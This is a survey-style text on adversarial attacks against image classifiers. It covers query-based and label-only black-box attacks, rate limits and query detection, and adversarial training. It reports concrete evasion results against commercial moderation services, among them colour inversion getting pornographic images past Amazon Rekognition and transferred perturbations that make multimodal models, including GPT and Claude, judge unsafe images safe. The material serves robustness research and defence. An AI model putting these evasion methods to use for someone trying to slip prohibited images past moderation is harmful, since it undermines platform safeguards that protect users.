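An attacker who can see the classifier's scores can also work by trial and error, without estimating the gradient. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) picked a random direction from a fixed set and tried adding it to the image and subtracting it. They implemented the method in fewer than 20 lines of code and also demonstrated it on Google Cloud Vision.

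*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses the whole perturbation budget, ε, from the start. The attacker first adds vertical stripes one pixel wide to the image, shifting each colour in each stripe at random by +ε or −ε. The attacker then repeatedly picks a square at a random position, shifts each colour inside it by +ε or −ε from the original image, and queries the target for new scores. The attacker keeps the change if it reduces the correct class's lead over the next class, and otherwise undoes it. On a 224×224 image, the squares start at about 50 pixels wide and get smaller as the attack proceeds.

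The attack was tested on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The query counts cover successful attacks only.

| Target | Failure rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

A median of one means that the stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half of the photographs. These attacks were untargeted, which partly explains why they needed far fewer queries than those of Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues. The shape of the changes also mattered. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the same number of scattered pixels instead of a square, the mean number of queries for ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 339. They attribute this to a square covering more of the patches that convolutional filters scan than any other shape of the same area.

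Random search can also expose weaknesses that a white-box attack misses. Some defences make a network's gradients misleading without removing the adversarial examples nearby. One such digit classifier was 62.4% accurate under PGD with a single start, but only 6.1% accurate under Square Attack with the same budget. PGD needed 10,000 restarts to do slightly better, reducing accuracy to 4.1%.

### When the service returns only a label

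An attacker who sees only labels cannot measure how small changes to an image affect the classifier's confidence. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only labels. It starts with an image that already gets a wrong label, such as random noise, or with a photograph of the desired class if the attack is targeted. It then moves this image towards the original picture while keeping the label wrong.

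Each step starts with a random sideways move that keeps the image at the same distance from the original. If the label is still wrong, the attacker moves slightly closer to the original and checks again. If the correct label comes back, the attacker discards the move. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways moves should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the attacker takes smaller steps.

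On ResNet-50 the final perturbations were about as small as those of white-box attacks, but each image took about 1.2 million queries, whereas one of the white-box methods needed only 37 gradient computations. Brendel and colleagues point out that a convincing image appears much earlier. In one example, the network still labelled a picture "Dalmatian" after about 10,000 queries, although people could clearly see a cat and no dog.

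They also attacked two models from Clarifai, one that recognised over 500 brands and one that recognised over 10,000 celebrities, using only the top name each model returned. For a few pictures, they found perturbations as small as those they had found for ImageNet networks. Most pictures needed much larger ones, which left slightly visible noise in some images. They presented five examples for each model and no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often.

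*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) needs fewer queries than the Boundary Attack because it uses the moves that the Boundary Attack discards. Starting from an image on the boundary, the attacker tests at least 100 small random changes and records which ones keep the wrong label. Adding up the directions of those changes and subtracting the others gives an estimate of the direction that leads most directly away from the correct class. The attacker takes a step that way, then uses binary search to return to the boundary at a point closer to the original image.

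The table gives the largest change to any pixel value, in 255ths, for the median of 100 ImageNet photographs attacked on a ResNet-50.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJumpAttack, untargeted | HopSkipJumpAttack, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 67 | 15 | 84 |
| 5,000 | 60 | 4 | 56 |
| 20,000 | 8 | 2 | 23 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the Boundary Attack, which minimises straight-line distance, but HopSkipJumpAttack also did clearly better on that measure. On CIFAR-10, about 70% of HopSkipJumpAttack's images were within 8/255 of the originals after 1,000 queries, a rate the Boundary Attack reached only after 20,000. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, the median image still differed from the original by more than the 16/255 that many studies allow, even after 20,000 queries.

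### Recent query counts

Several newer label-only attacks search only over patterns of signs, which set whether each pixel value is raised or lowered, because strong perturbations usually change every value by the full budget. RayS flips the signs in one half of the pattern, then the other half, then each quarter, and so on, keeping a flip if the new pattern reaches the decision boundary at a shorter distance. Its successor, ADBA, saves queries by comparing two candidate patterns directly instead of measuring each one's distance to the boundary.

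Work in 2025 and 2026 has focused on better starting points and faster searches. In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) added momentum to the search, so that each step keeps part of the previous step's direction. Their attack needed fewer queries than 13 earlier methods. Liu, Zhang and colleagues use statistics of the image to choose the starting pattern without sending any queries, and report their clearest gains when few queries are available.

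Targeted attacks use a large share of their queries to find any pattern that leads to the desired class. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) made patterns from the signs of the difference between the original picture and a photograph of the desired class. On ImageNet, 10.1% of these patterns reached that class at some strength, compared with 0.5% of patterns made from photographs of other classes. The attack generates varied patterns of this kind and tests each with a single query. It had the highest success rate of six methods at limits of 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 queries, including against adversarially trained models.

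These limits are hundreds of times lower than the 2018 median of 2.7 million queries. However, the two figures do not measure the same thing, because the best method at 5,000 queries may still fail on many images.

The lowest query count against a commercial service came from combining queries with surrogate models. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 surrogates and a perturbation budget of 12/255 against Google Cloud Vision. The attack changed the top label on 91% of 100 photographs, with an average of 2.9 queries per image. But any new top label counted as a success, and the service's labels overlap. In the skiing demonstration, the service returned both "dog" and "dog like mammal", so a switch between those two would have counted as a success.

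### What the operator can do

An operator can make query attacks harder by returning less information. In experiments by Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, the median attack needed about four times as many queries when the system returned only the top score, and over 200 times as many when it returned no scores. Newer attacks that need only the label have removed much of this protection, but seeing scores still helps the attacker.

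Strict rate limits slow an attacker down. In 2019, according to Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, 2.7 million queries take 25 hours, but 5,000 take less than three minutes. A limit of 100 uploads a day would stretch those 5,000 queries over 50 days. Prices have a similar effect. In 2018, Clarifai's nudity detector cost at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, so a million queries cost about $2,400, while 5,000 cost about $6.

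Operators can also detect query attacks from the pictures they send, which come in long runs of nearly identical images that ordinary customers rarely upload. A detector can keep a record of recent uploads, compare each new picture with them, and block an account that sends too many close matches. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright expected this kind of filter to stop label-only attacks that need many queries. Attackers have since adapted and reduced this protection. Blacklight, a well-known detector of this type, flagged none of the attacks that Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran against it.

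Even a perfect detector of repeated queries would miss a transferred attack, because the attacker uploads only one finished image. Hiding the model's scores doesn't help either, since the attacker doesn't need them. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PUBDEF*, therefore treat transfer from public models as the main threat to a service that already keeps its parameters secret, hides its scores and monitors queries. They argue that this threat matters most where a single failed attempt exposes the attacker, as it may in authentication or malware detection. A transferred attack is less reliable than one that uses many queries, but it needs only a downloaded model and a known attack algorithm.

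## Measured failures of image classifiers in service

Researchers have measured how often commercial image classifiers fail under transferred attacks, random noise and edits that any photo app can make. In nearly all of these measurements, they sent their own test pictures to a service as a demonstration. Records of real misuse are much rarer and seldom include a rate.

### Simple edits against three moderation services

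The most detailed recent figures come from Alecci and colleagues, who tested Amazon Rekognition, Google SafeSearch and OpenAI's moderation service. They first sent each service the same random sample of 1,000 pornographic images, unaltered. OpenAI's service flagged 912, Amazon's 962 and Google's 985. The success rates below are the shares of these flagged images that the service no longer flagged after an edit.

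Three of the edits have no strength setting: inverting the colours, converting the picture to greyscale, and swapping the red, green and blue channels. The table gives each success rate and the equivalent number of pictures.

| Edit | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted colours | 43.97% (423) | 6.29% (62) | 8.11% (74) |
| Greyscale | 1.77% (17) | 1.12% (11) | 4.17% (38) |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.12% (30) | 0.81% (8) | 1.32% (12) |

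With samples of this size, chance could move Amazon's rate for inverted colours by about 3 points in either direction, and Google's and OpenAI's by less than 2. Amazon's service was clearly the easiest to fool in this way, but the gap between Google and OpenAI could be due to chance. The counting method did not favour the attack on Amazon, because Alecci and colleagues counted an inverted picture as a success there only if it lost every moderation label. With Google, a picture only had to drop below "likely".

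Amazon's service performed well on greyscale images, which have no colour but keep light and dark areas as they were. Inversion swaps light and dark. This suggests that the reversed brightness, rather than the strange colours, caused most of the errors on inverted images. Amazon does not publish enough about its model for outsiders to check this.

Other edits, such as blur and random noise, can destroy the picture if they are strong enough. Alecci and colleagues therefore set a minimum similarity between the edited picture and the original, using a score that compares their structure at several scales and equals 1 for identical pictures. At a minimum of 0.6, adding scattered black and white pixels got 45.53% of flagged pictures past Amazon's service, 31.68% past Google's and 30.37% past OpenAI's. Without a minimum, some level of random noise changed OpenAI's decision on every flagged picture,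 but this result means little because the strongest noise may have left little to recognise.

The researchers then tested OpenAI's service alone on two more collections. UnsafeBench is a set of safe and unsafe pictures, from which they kept the sexual, violent and self-harm categories. Hateful Memes consists of pictures with text on them.

| Collection | Flagged before editing | Inverted colours | Greyscale | Swapped channels |
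|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornographic sample | 912 of 1,000 | 8.11% | 4.17% | 1.32% |
| UnsafeBench, three categories | 704 of 3,010 | 34.66% | 16.34% | 16.90% |
| Hateful Memes | 1,337 of 11,605 | 21.47% | 13.61% | 14.14% |

A single success rate for "OpenAI's moderation" would therefore be misleading, since the same edit worked four times as often on one collection as on another. Within UnsafeBench, self-harm pictures were the easiest to get past the service and violent ones the hardest. The success rate may differ between collections because explicit pictures are clear cases, while many flagged pictures in the other two may have been close to the service's threshold. Almost any change to such a picture, deliberate or not, can alter the decision.

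OpenAI's documentation lists hate and harassment as categories that the service checks only in text. The service presumably flagged the memes for something else, such as violence, so the 21.47% result is a poor measure of how well it recognises hateful memes.

### Why these failures need no gradient

An attacker needs the gradient only when each pixel can change just slightly, because the small changes then have to add up. Inverting a picture is a visible change that turns a white pixel black, a shift of 255 brightness steps, while a typical perturbation budget allows 8. A change that large can move the picture across a decision boundary even if its direction wasn't carefully chosen.

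The edit also has to leave the content recognisable to people. They can still tell what a photographic negative shows because the outlines stay in place, but a classifier whose training data included few negatives may rely on cues that inversion reverses. The attacker needs no surrogate model or knowledge of the particular service, and can apply the same edit to every picture.

Single-edit rates also understate how often a persistent uploader could succeed, because someone who tries several edits on the same picture needs only one to work. The success rate for the whole set is at least as high as for the best edit in it. But the platform can see each failed upload, and viewers will notice inverted colours or a covering of specks. A perturbation computed on a surrogate avoids both problems when it works.

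### Transferred attacks on cloud services

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) is the largest test of such perturbations on cloud services, covering image recognition from Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. For object recognition, it applied 180 combinations of surrogate model and attack algorithm to 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes, producing 36,000 adversarial examples. Each pixel value could change by up to 0.1, or about 25/255, which left mild but visible noise.

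The services returned several labels for each picture, from lists that did not match ImageNet's. Mao and colleagues therefore wrote a list of acceptable labels for each class and service. For example, "sports" could count as correct for a baseball. They counted a picture as misclassified if no acceptable label came back with enough confidence. The misclassification rates include any mistakes that a service also made on the unaltered pictures.

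The misclassification rates were modest when averaged over all the attacks on surrogates from the ResNet family. The researchers then tried a method that used no gradients. They raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1 at random, and repeated this up to 1,000 times until a surrogate misclassified the image.

| Service | Average of attacks computed on ResNets | Random noise chosen with a surrogate |
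|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 36.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 25.4% |

Random noise did better than the average attack on every service. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the overall size of the change. The random patterns moved every pixel value by the full amount allowed, while several gradient-based attacks were designed to keep the change small or stopped short of the limit at many pixels. Misclassification correlated strongly with the Euclidean (L2) size of the perturbation (above 0.8) and much more weakly with the largest change to any pixel (at most 0.41). This also helps explain why FGSM, which moves almost every pixel by the full amount, fooled the services about 7 percentage points more often than a ten-step attack did.

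Gradients still helped when the attacker chose a good surrogate. The effects that Mao and colleagues estimated for a second family of surrogates add up to misclassification rates of about 45% on Google's service and 29% on Amazon's for FGSM computed on VGG-16, both higher than the rates for random noise. An attacker who could not compare surrogates in advance would not know to choose VGG-16. Building surrogates from publicly available pretrained networks made untargeted attacks slightly less successful and targeted attacks slightly more successful. No family of networks was best in every case.

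On a second task, labelling faces as male or female, average error rates under attack ranged from 2.8% to 11.7%, depending on the service and the direction of the error. Amazon's service did best on this task. Alibaba's had the lowest misclassification rate for objects but was one of the two easiest to push towards a particular wrong label. Mao and colleagues warn readers not to rank the companies by these results, and all four have had years to change their models since.

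### What small samples can show

More recent tests on cloud services tend to be much smaller and serve as a final check on a new attack. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, computed perturbations on Inception-v3 and sent 60 images to Baidu's recognition service, which has over 100,000 categories. They counted an attack as successful if the top label was wrong or, under a stricter rule, if none of the top five was right. Their attack beat the rival methods by at least 5% on both measures.

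On 60 images, a difference of 5 percentage points is three images. Suppose the new attack succeeded on three images where the old one failed, and the two gave the same result on the other 57. If the attacks were equally good, one or the other would come out ahead on all three about a quarter of the time. If the same difference came from more than three disagreements, the evidence for a real difference would be weaker still. The success rate of a single attack is also imprecise, since a measured rate of 50% on 60 random images is compatible with a true rate from about 37% to 63%.

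A small test can still show that an attack works on a live service, since one clear success is enough. It can also reveal large differences, such as the gap between Amazon and Google on inverted pictures, which would be about 26 successes against 4 in a sample of 60. A small test is much less useful for ruling out a threat. If an attack failed on all 60 images, its true success rate could still be nearly 5%, or almost 50,000 pictures in a million uploads.

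A large set of adversarial examples can still be a weak basis for conclusions about pictures in general. The 36,000 examples of Mao and colleagues all came from the same 200 photographs in ten classes, so they are better suited to comparing attacks.

### Commercial multimodal models

Companies increasingly use multimodal models, which accept images and text and answer in text, for jobs that once needed a dedicated classifier. OpenAI says its moderation service is built on one of them, GPT-4o. Such a model has no fixed list of categories, but it works as a classifier when asked to name the main object in a picture or decide whether the picture is safe.

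Ordinary image classifiers can serve as surrogates for commercial models. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) used three of them to compute perturbations at 16/255, then measured how often five commercial models still classified the perturbed pictures correctly. The momentum attack in the table is a long-established refinement of iterated FGSM. The paper's own attack averages gradients from many points around the current image before each step.

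| Model | Unaltered | Momentum attack | The paper's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.1% | 77.0% | 43.1% |
| GPT mini | 84.0% | 77.3% | 37.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 85.6% | 81.8% | 61.1% |
| Gemini Flash | 80.9% | 76.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 68.3% | 61.0% | 40.0% |
| Average | 79.18% | 74.72% | 47.54% |

A tester who used only the older attack would have concluded that GPT-4o was practically immune. Claude Sonnet got almost a third of the unaltered pictures wrong (first column), so counting every wrong answer as a successful attack would include many mistakes that the attack didn't cause.

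The wording of the question also changes the result. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested 100 perturbed images with two prompts. One named the correct object and asked whether the image was a photo of it, yes or no. The other asked what the main object was, and a language model judged the answer. Against GPT-4o, the strongest attack succeeded on 57% of images with the first prompt and 75% with the second. The rate rose from 61% to 82% for Claude 3.5 but fell from 91% to 81% for Qwen2-VL. Naming the correct object seems to have helped GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 but not Qwen2-VL.

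In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models describe a particular different picture, whereas the attacks above only had to make the model miss the correct answer. They computed perturbations on three public CLIP models, without querying the ten commercial systems they tested. At a perturbation size of 16/255, the attack succeeded on 77.1% of images on average, including 77.2% for GPT-5.4, 81.6% for Claude 4.6 and 80.9% for Gemini 3.1. On six of the models, the average success rate fell from 81.4% at 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255.

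Ten years earlier, targeted examples computed on four networks produced labels close to the intended one only 18% of the time on Clarifai's service. Part of the increase comes from a looser definition of success. Nie and colleagues asked each model to caption the perturbed image and the intended one, and counted a success when a language model scored the captions' similarity above 0.5. A caption that shares the setting and a few objects might pass, whereas a label-based test would require the intended label out of a thousand.

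The moderation test measured only whether the model detected a given kind of unsafe content in an image. Across four UnsafeBench categories, GPT-5.5 detected an average of 76.3% of the unsafe images before the attack and 9.1% after it. Claude Opus 4.8's average fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. The models sometimes justified a "safe" verdict by describing a harmless scene, such as a decorated kitchen. Letting a model reason for longer before it described an image did not reliably protect it, and the attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 was slightly higher with high reasoning effort, at 70% instead of 64%.

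Other results from 2026 are similar but less precise. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports success rates of up to 93% against GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without querying the target, and up to 97% with a limited number of queries. These are best cases, not typical rates, but the small difference between them suggests that an attacker who cannot query the target loses little. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of perturbed images shown to AI shopping agents, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 13% to 16% of the time with one surrogate, 41% with two and 45% with four. The paper describes these figures as rounded.

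All of these researchers submitted images directly to a model. A platform may resize or compress an upload first, combine several classifiers, or send doubtful cases to a person. Each of these steps could lower the attacks' success rate, so the figures describe the models and not a complete moderation system.

### Stickers and patterned cars

A physical attack changes the object in front of the camera instead of the image file, so it has to work at different distances and angles and in different light. In the best-known example, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A road-sign classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen in every picture taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of video frames recorded from a moving car. This was a white-box attack, because they designed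 the stickers using the parameters of a research classifier they had trained themselves. It did not show that any car on the road would misread the sign.

A demonstration in August 2026 used a camera network that is in service. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), the security researcher Bill Swearingen and the video producers Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a camera made by Flock, whose products read licence plates. This was the first public test of Swearingen's project, noRecognition. He said afterwards that they had "proved it was effective", but TechSpot gives no success rate. One car passing one camera could escape notice for other reasons, such as glare or an unlucky angle. Measuring the pattern's effect would require driving the same car past repeatedly, with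 and without the pattern, and comparing how often the system registered a vehicle.

Swearingen says he developed his patterns by running about 31 million tests at home, using a learning system that paints a pattern, checks whether detection software still recognises the object, and tries again. He says the resulting patterns defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried, including software used in systems associated with Flock, but no success rate is available for any of them.

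These tests targeted detectors, not classifiers. A detector locates the objects in a scene before it labels them, and the car pattern is meant to stop it from finding the vehicle. A successful test would therefore not show that a classifier would mislabel the car, and a defence that protects a classifier might not protect a detector.

### What real attackers do

None of these studies observed an attack by someone trying to get banned material onto a platform. In a 2022 paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that people who attack machine-learning systems in practice mostly use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given research on computed attacks a low priority. In one case study, they examined phishing pages that had evaded a security company's image-based detector. The makers of these pages had used tricks such as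 blurring or cropping company logos. These tricks, documented in real use against an image classifier, are much more like the edits that Alecci and colleagues tested than like PGD.

An attacker might not bother with gradients, because inverting a picture's colours takes almost no effort and got 44% of flagged pictures past Amazon's service. A spammer with thousands of pictures can accept a low success rate, as long as failed uploads have no serious consequences.

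The argument is weaker for attackers who have much to lose if an attempt fails, or who need the picture to look normal. Computed perturbations now offer them much more than simple edits do. Inversion changed OpenAI's decision on about a third of the flagged UnsafeBench pictures, while Nie and colleagues' attack removed nearly nine-tenths of GPT-5.5's detections on the same benchmark, although the models and categories differed. Their code is public, and computing one image takes about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card. In 2022, an attacker would have had to understand and assemble much more of the method to carry out a comparable attack.

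Records of misuse may also underrepresent computed attacks. A moderator who sees a blurred logo or an inverted photograph can recognise the trick. When a subtle perturbation works, the picture looks ordinary and is classified as "safe", so the platform has no reason to examine it. The records are good evidence that simple tricks are common but weaker evidence that nobody uses computed attacks, so an operator has reason to test against both.

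## Adversarial training with single-step and multi-step attacks

Researchers have trained classifiers on adversarial examples since discovering them, but many of the resulting models only looked robust. They usually compute the attacks on the model being trained, so each update changes the attack as well as the classifier. Training can then lower the loss by weakening the attack, while leaving the model almost as easy to fool as before.

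### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the lowest average loss after an attacker has done as much damage to each image as the budget allows. Mądry and colleagues write this as

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over images x and their correct labels y, δ is the perturbation, and ‖δ‖∞ is its largest change to any pixel value. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. If the whole expression is close to zero, hardly any image has a damaging perturbation within the budget, whichever algorithm the attacker uses. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with an attack such as FGSM or PGD:

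1. Take a batch of training images, for instance 128, with their correct labels.
2. Attack these images using the current model's gradient, with one step for FGSM or several for PGD.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images with the correct labels, and adjust θ to lower it.
4. Take the next batch and compute new attacks, because the model has changed.

The third step treats the perturbation as fixed, although changing θ may also change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth functions, because small allowed shifts from the worst perturbation don't noticeably raise the loss, so only the direct effect of θ on the loss matters. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because ReLU units aren't smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training. But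 the shortcut relies on the attack finding a perturbation close to the worst one, and single-step attacks often fail to do so.

### What each attack step costs

Computing a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Ordinary training computes one gradient per batch, to update θ. An attack of K steps adds K more, so each batch takes about K + 1 times as much computation.

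The timings in *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) fit this estimate. On one consumer graphics card, an epoch (one pass through the training set) of CIFAR-10 took 25 seconds with a single-step attack and 105 seconds with a seven-step attack. These times are 1.9 and 8.0 times the 13 seconds taken by "free" adversarial training, which computes only one gradient per update. It uses the same backward pass to update the perturbation and the parameters, and repeats each batch several times so that the perturbation can improve.

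On ImageNet, where ordinary training was already expensive, multiplying the cost by eight or more was a serious obstacle. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues therefore used a single-step attack to train an Inception v3 network. Their attack was a variant of FGSM that pushes each image towards the label the model considers least likely:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL))

The minus sign is there because the attacker wants to lower the loss for the wrong label, y_LL. The trained model resisted single-step attacks but not multi-step ones. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that black-box attackers would have little success, because multi-step attacks rarely transferred between models in their tests.

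### How training can weaken the attack

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why that conclusion was wrong. Replacing the inner maximum with FGSM changes the objective to

min_θ E_(x,y) [ L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y) ]

The parameters θ now determine both how the model classifies the perturbed image and, through the gradient, what the perturbation is. A flexible enough model can therefore reach a low training loss in two ways. It can have a low loss everywhere within the budget, which is what the developer wants, or its gradient at the original image can point in a harmless direction, so that FGSM produces an easy image while much harder ones remain nearby. Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate minimum.

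A hypothetical one-pixel image shows the difference. Suppose an attack can change the pixel by up to 8 brightness levels. The loss is 0.1 at the original image, 0.1 if the pixel is 8 levels darker, and 3.0 if it is 8 levels brighter. FGSM uses only the slope of the loss at the original image.

| Model | Slope at the original image | FGSM moves the pixel by | Loss after FGSM | Worst loss within the budget |
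|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | Upwards with brightness | +8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Robust | Upwards with brightness | +8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Degenerate | Downwards with brightness | −8 | 0.1 | 3.0 |

The degenerate model needs only a ripple in its loss, perhaps half a brightness step wide, to reverse the slope at the original image. Everywhere else it can be the same as the untrained model. Single-step training measures only the loss after FGSM, which is slightly lower for the degenerate model than for the robust one.

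This is different from memorising a particular set of attacks, because a model that had merely memorised its own adversarial examples could still produce ones that fool other networks. When Tramèr and colleagues computed single-step attacks on an ordinary Inception v3, Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the results. It misclassified 31.1% when the attacks were computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3, so training had made the attack itself less effective.

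### Evidence from Inception v3

Tramèr and colleagues first compared the single-step attack with a multi-step one on 1,000 test images. The single-step attack reached on average 19% of the multi-step attack's loss on the ordinary Inception v3, and 7% on Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained version. An attack can work well at 19%, because the loss keeps rising long after the label has changed. The average cosine similarity between the single-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 on the ordinary model to 0.02 on the adversarially trained one, where their directions were almost unrelated.

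This happened because the adversarially trained model's gradient pointed the wrong way, not because it vanished. Its average length was larger, at 0.17 compared with 0.10.

If small ripples around the original image are the problem, an attacker can move away from them before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues' random-step attack does this:

x′ = x + α · sign(N(0, I))

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓ′L(θ, x′, y))

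N(0, I) stands for a list of independent, normally distributed random numbers, one for each pixel value. With α = ε/2, the attacker first moves every value up or down at random by ε/2, then moves it by another ε/2 in the direction of the gradient's sign at the new point. The two steps cancel for about half of the pixel values, leaving them unchanged. If the loss were linear, this attack would increase it half as much as FGSM on average.

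The table gives error rates on ImageNet test images with a budget of 16/256. All the attacks target the least likely label. Inception ResNet v2 is a larger network that Tramèr and colleagues trained in the same way.

| Attack | Inception v3, ordinary | Inception v3, adversarially trained | Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% | 19.6% | 19.8% |
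| One step, computed on the model itself | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| One step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

The adversarially trained Inception v3 resists the attack used in its training, which raises its error by less than 5 percentage points. An attack transferred from Inception v4 raises the error to 36.3% without using the model's parameters. The attack with the random step raises it to 64.8% and needs no more gradient computations than the training attack.

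On this model, starting with a random step worked even better than starting with a gradient step (58.3%). The other adversarially trained network was more vulnerable to two gradient steps, so its gradients were still of some use. Adversarial training helped both networks against transferred attacks, but much less than one would expect from the white-box figures.

### Gradient masking in other defences

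Single-step training is one cause of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead attacks although adversarial examples still exist nearby. Other defences build the problem into the classifier. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes three kinds of these "obfuscated gradients":

- **Shattered gradients** come from an operation with no usable derivative, such as rounding, or from numerical instability.
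- **Stochastic gradients** come from random changes to the network or the input, so that repeated computations on the same picture disagree.
- **Exploding and vanishing gradients** often come from running a network many times and feeding each output back in as the next input, which can make the gradient enormous or almost zero.

Obfuscated gradients make adversarial examples harder to find but do not remove them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that were supposed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they developed ways around each kind.

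Comparing white-box and black-box attacks can reveal gradient masking, since a black-box attack should never do better than a white-box one. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats high accuracy under white-box attack but low accuracy under black-box attack as a strong sign of obfuscated gradients. It treats high white-box accuracy with fair black-box accuracy as a sign that the model has both masking and real robustness. The adversarially trained Inception v3 seems to have both.

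Masking is particularly unhelpful for a deployed classifier with secret parameters, because outsiders already lack its gradient.

### Training on multi-step attacks

Mądry and colleagues addressed this by training on projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack. Distorting the loss only near the original image no longer protects the model, because PGD computes most of its gradients at other points within the perturbation budget. To mislead PGD, the gradients would have to point the wrong way along most of its path.

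For adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Madry et al. used attacks with seven steps of 2/255 within a perturbation budget of 8/255. They did not restart the attack several times for each batch, because every image gets a new random start in the next epoch. On MNIST they used 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3. The MNIST network was 98.8% accurate on unaltered digits and 89.3% accurate under their hardest attack, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts. Its accuracy dropped sharply once the budget went slightly above the 0.3 used in training.

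FGSM training at the same budgets produced networks with no robustness to PGD. At smaller budgets, the loss was often close enough to linear that FGSM found nearly the same images as PGD, which made single-step training a reasonable choice.

Multi-step training also needs a larger network. A robust classifier has to correctly label every image in a small cube around each training picture, not just the picture itself, which takes a more complicated decision boundary. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks on PGD examples, the networks gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task from unaltered images. For CIFAR-10, the researchers made a standard ResNet ten times as wide.

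Their result has held up well. On an early leaderboard in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, their CIFAR-10 network had 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of automated attacks, close to the 45.8% it had under their own hardest attack. Four defences published in 2019 and 2020 scored 1.35% or less on the same leaderboard.

PGD training took longer to reach ImageNet. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) was the first paper to report it at that scale, using 53 machines, three of them as backups. Other researchers later broke the additional defence it proposed. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) trained with 30 attack steps, which took about 30 times as much computation as ordinary training. On 128 data-centre graphics cards, a ResNet-101 took 38 hours and a ResNet-152 took 52, or about 4,900 and 6,700 card-hours.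 In a note added to their paper in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues called multi-step training the state of the art for resisting a fixed type of perturbation, in both white-box and black-box settings.

### Repairing single-step training

Wong and colleagues found that small changes could make single-step training work after all. They started each perturbation at a random point within the budget, took one gradient step of 1.25ε, and clipped the result. The table shows the results of varying the start and the step on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. They measured robust accuracy against a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts.

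| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

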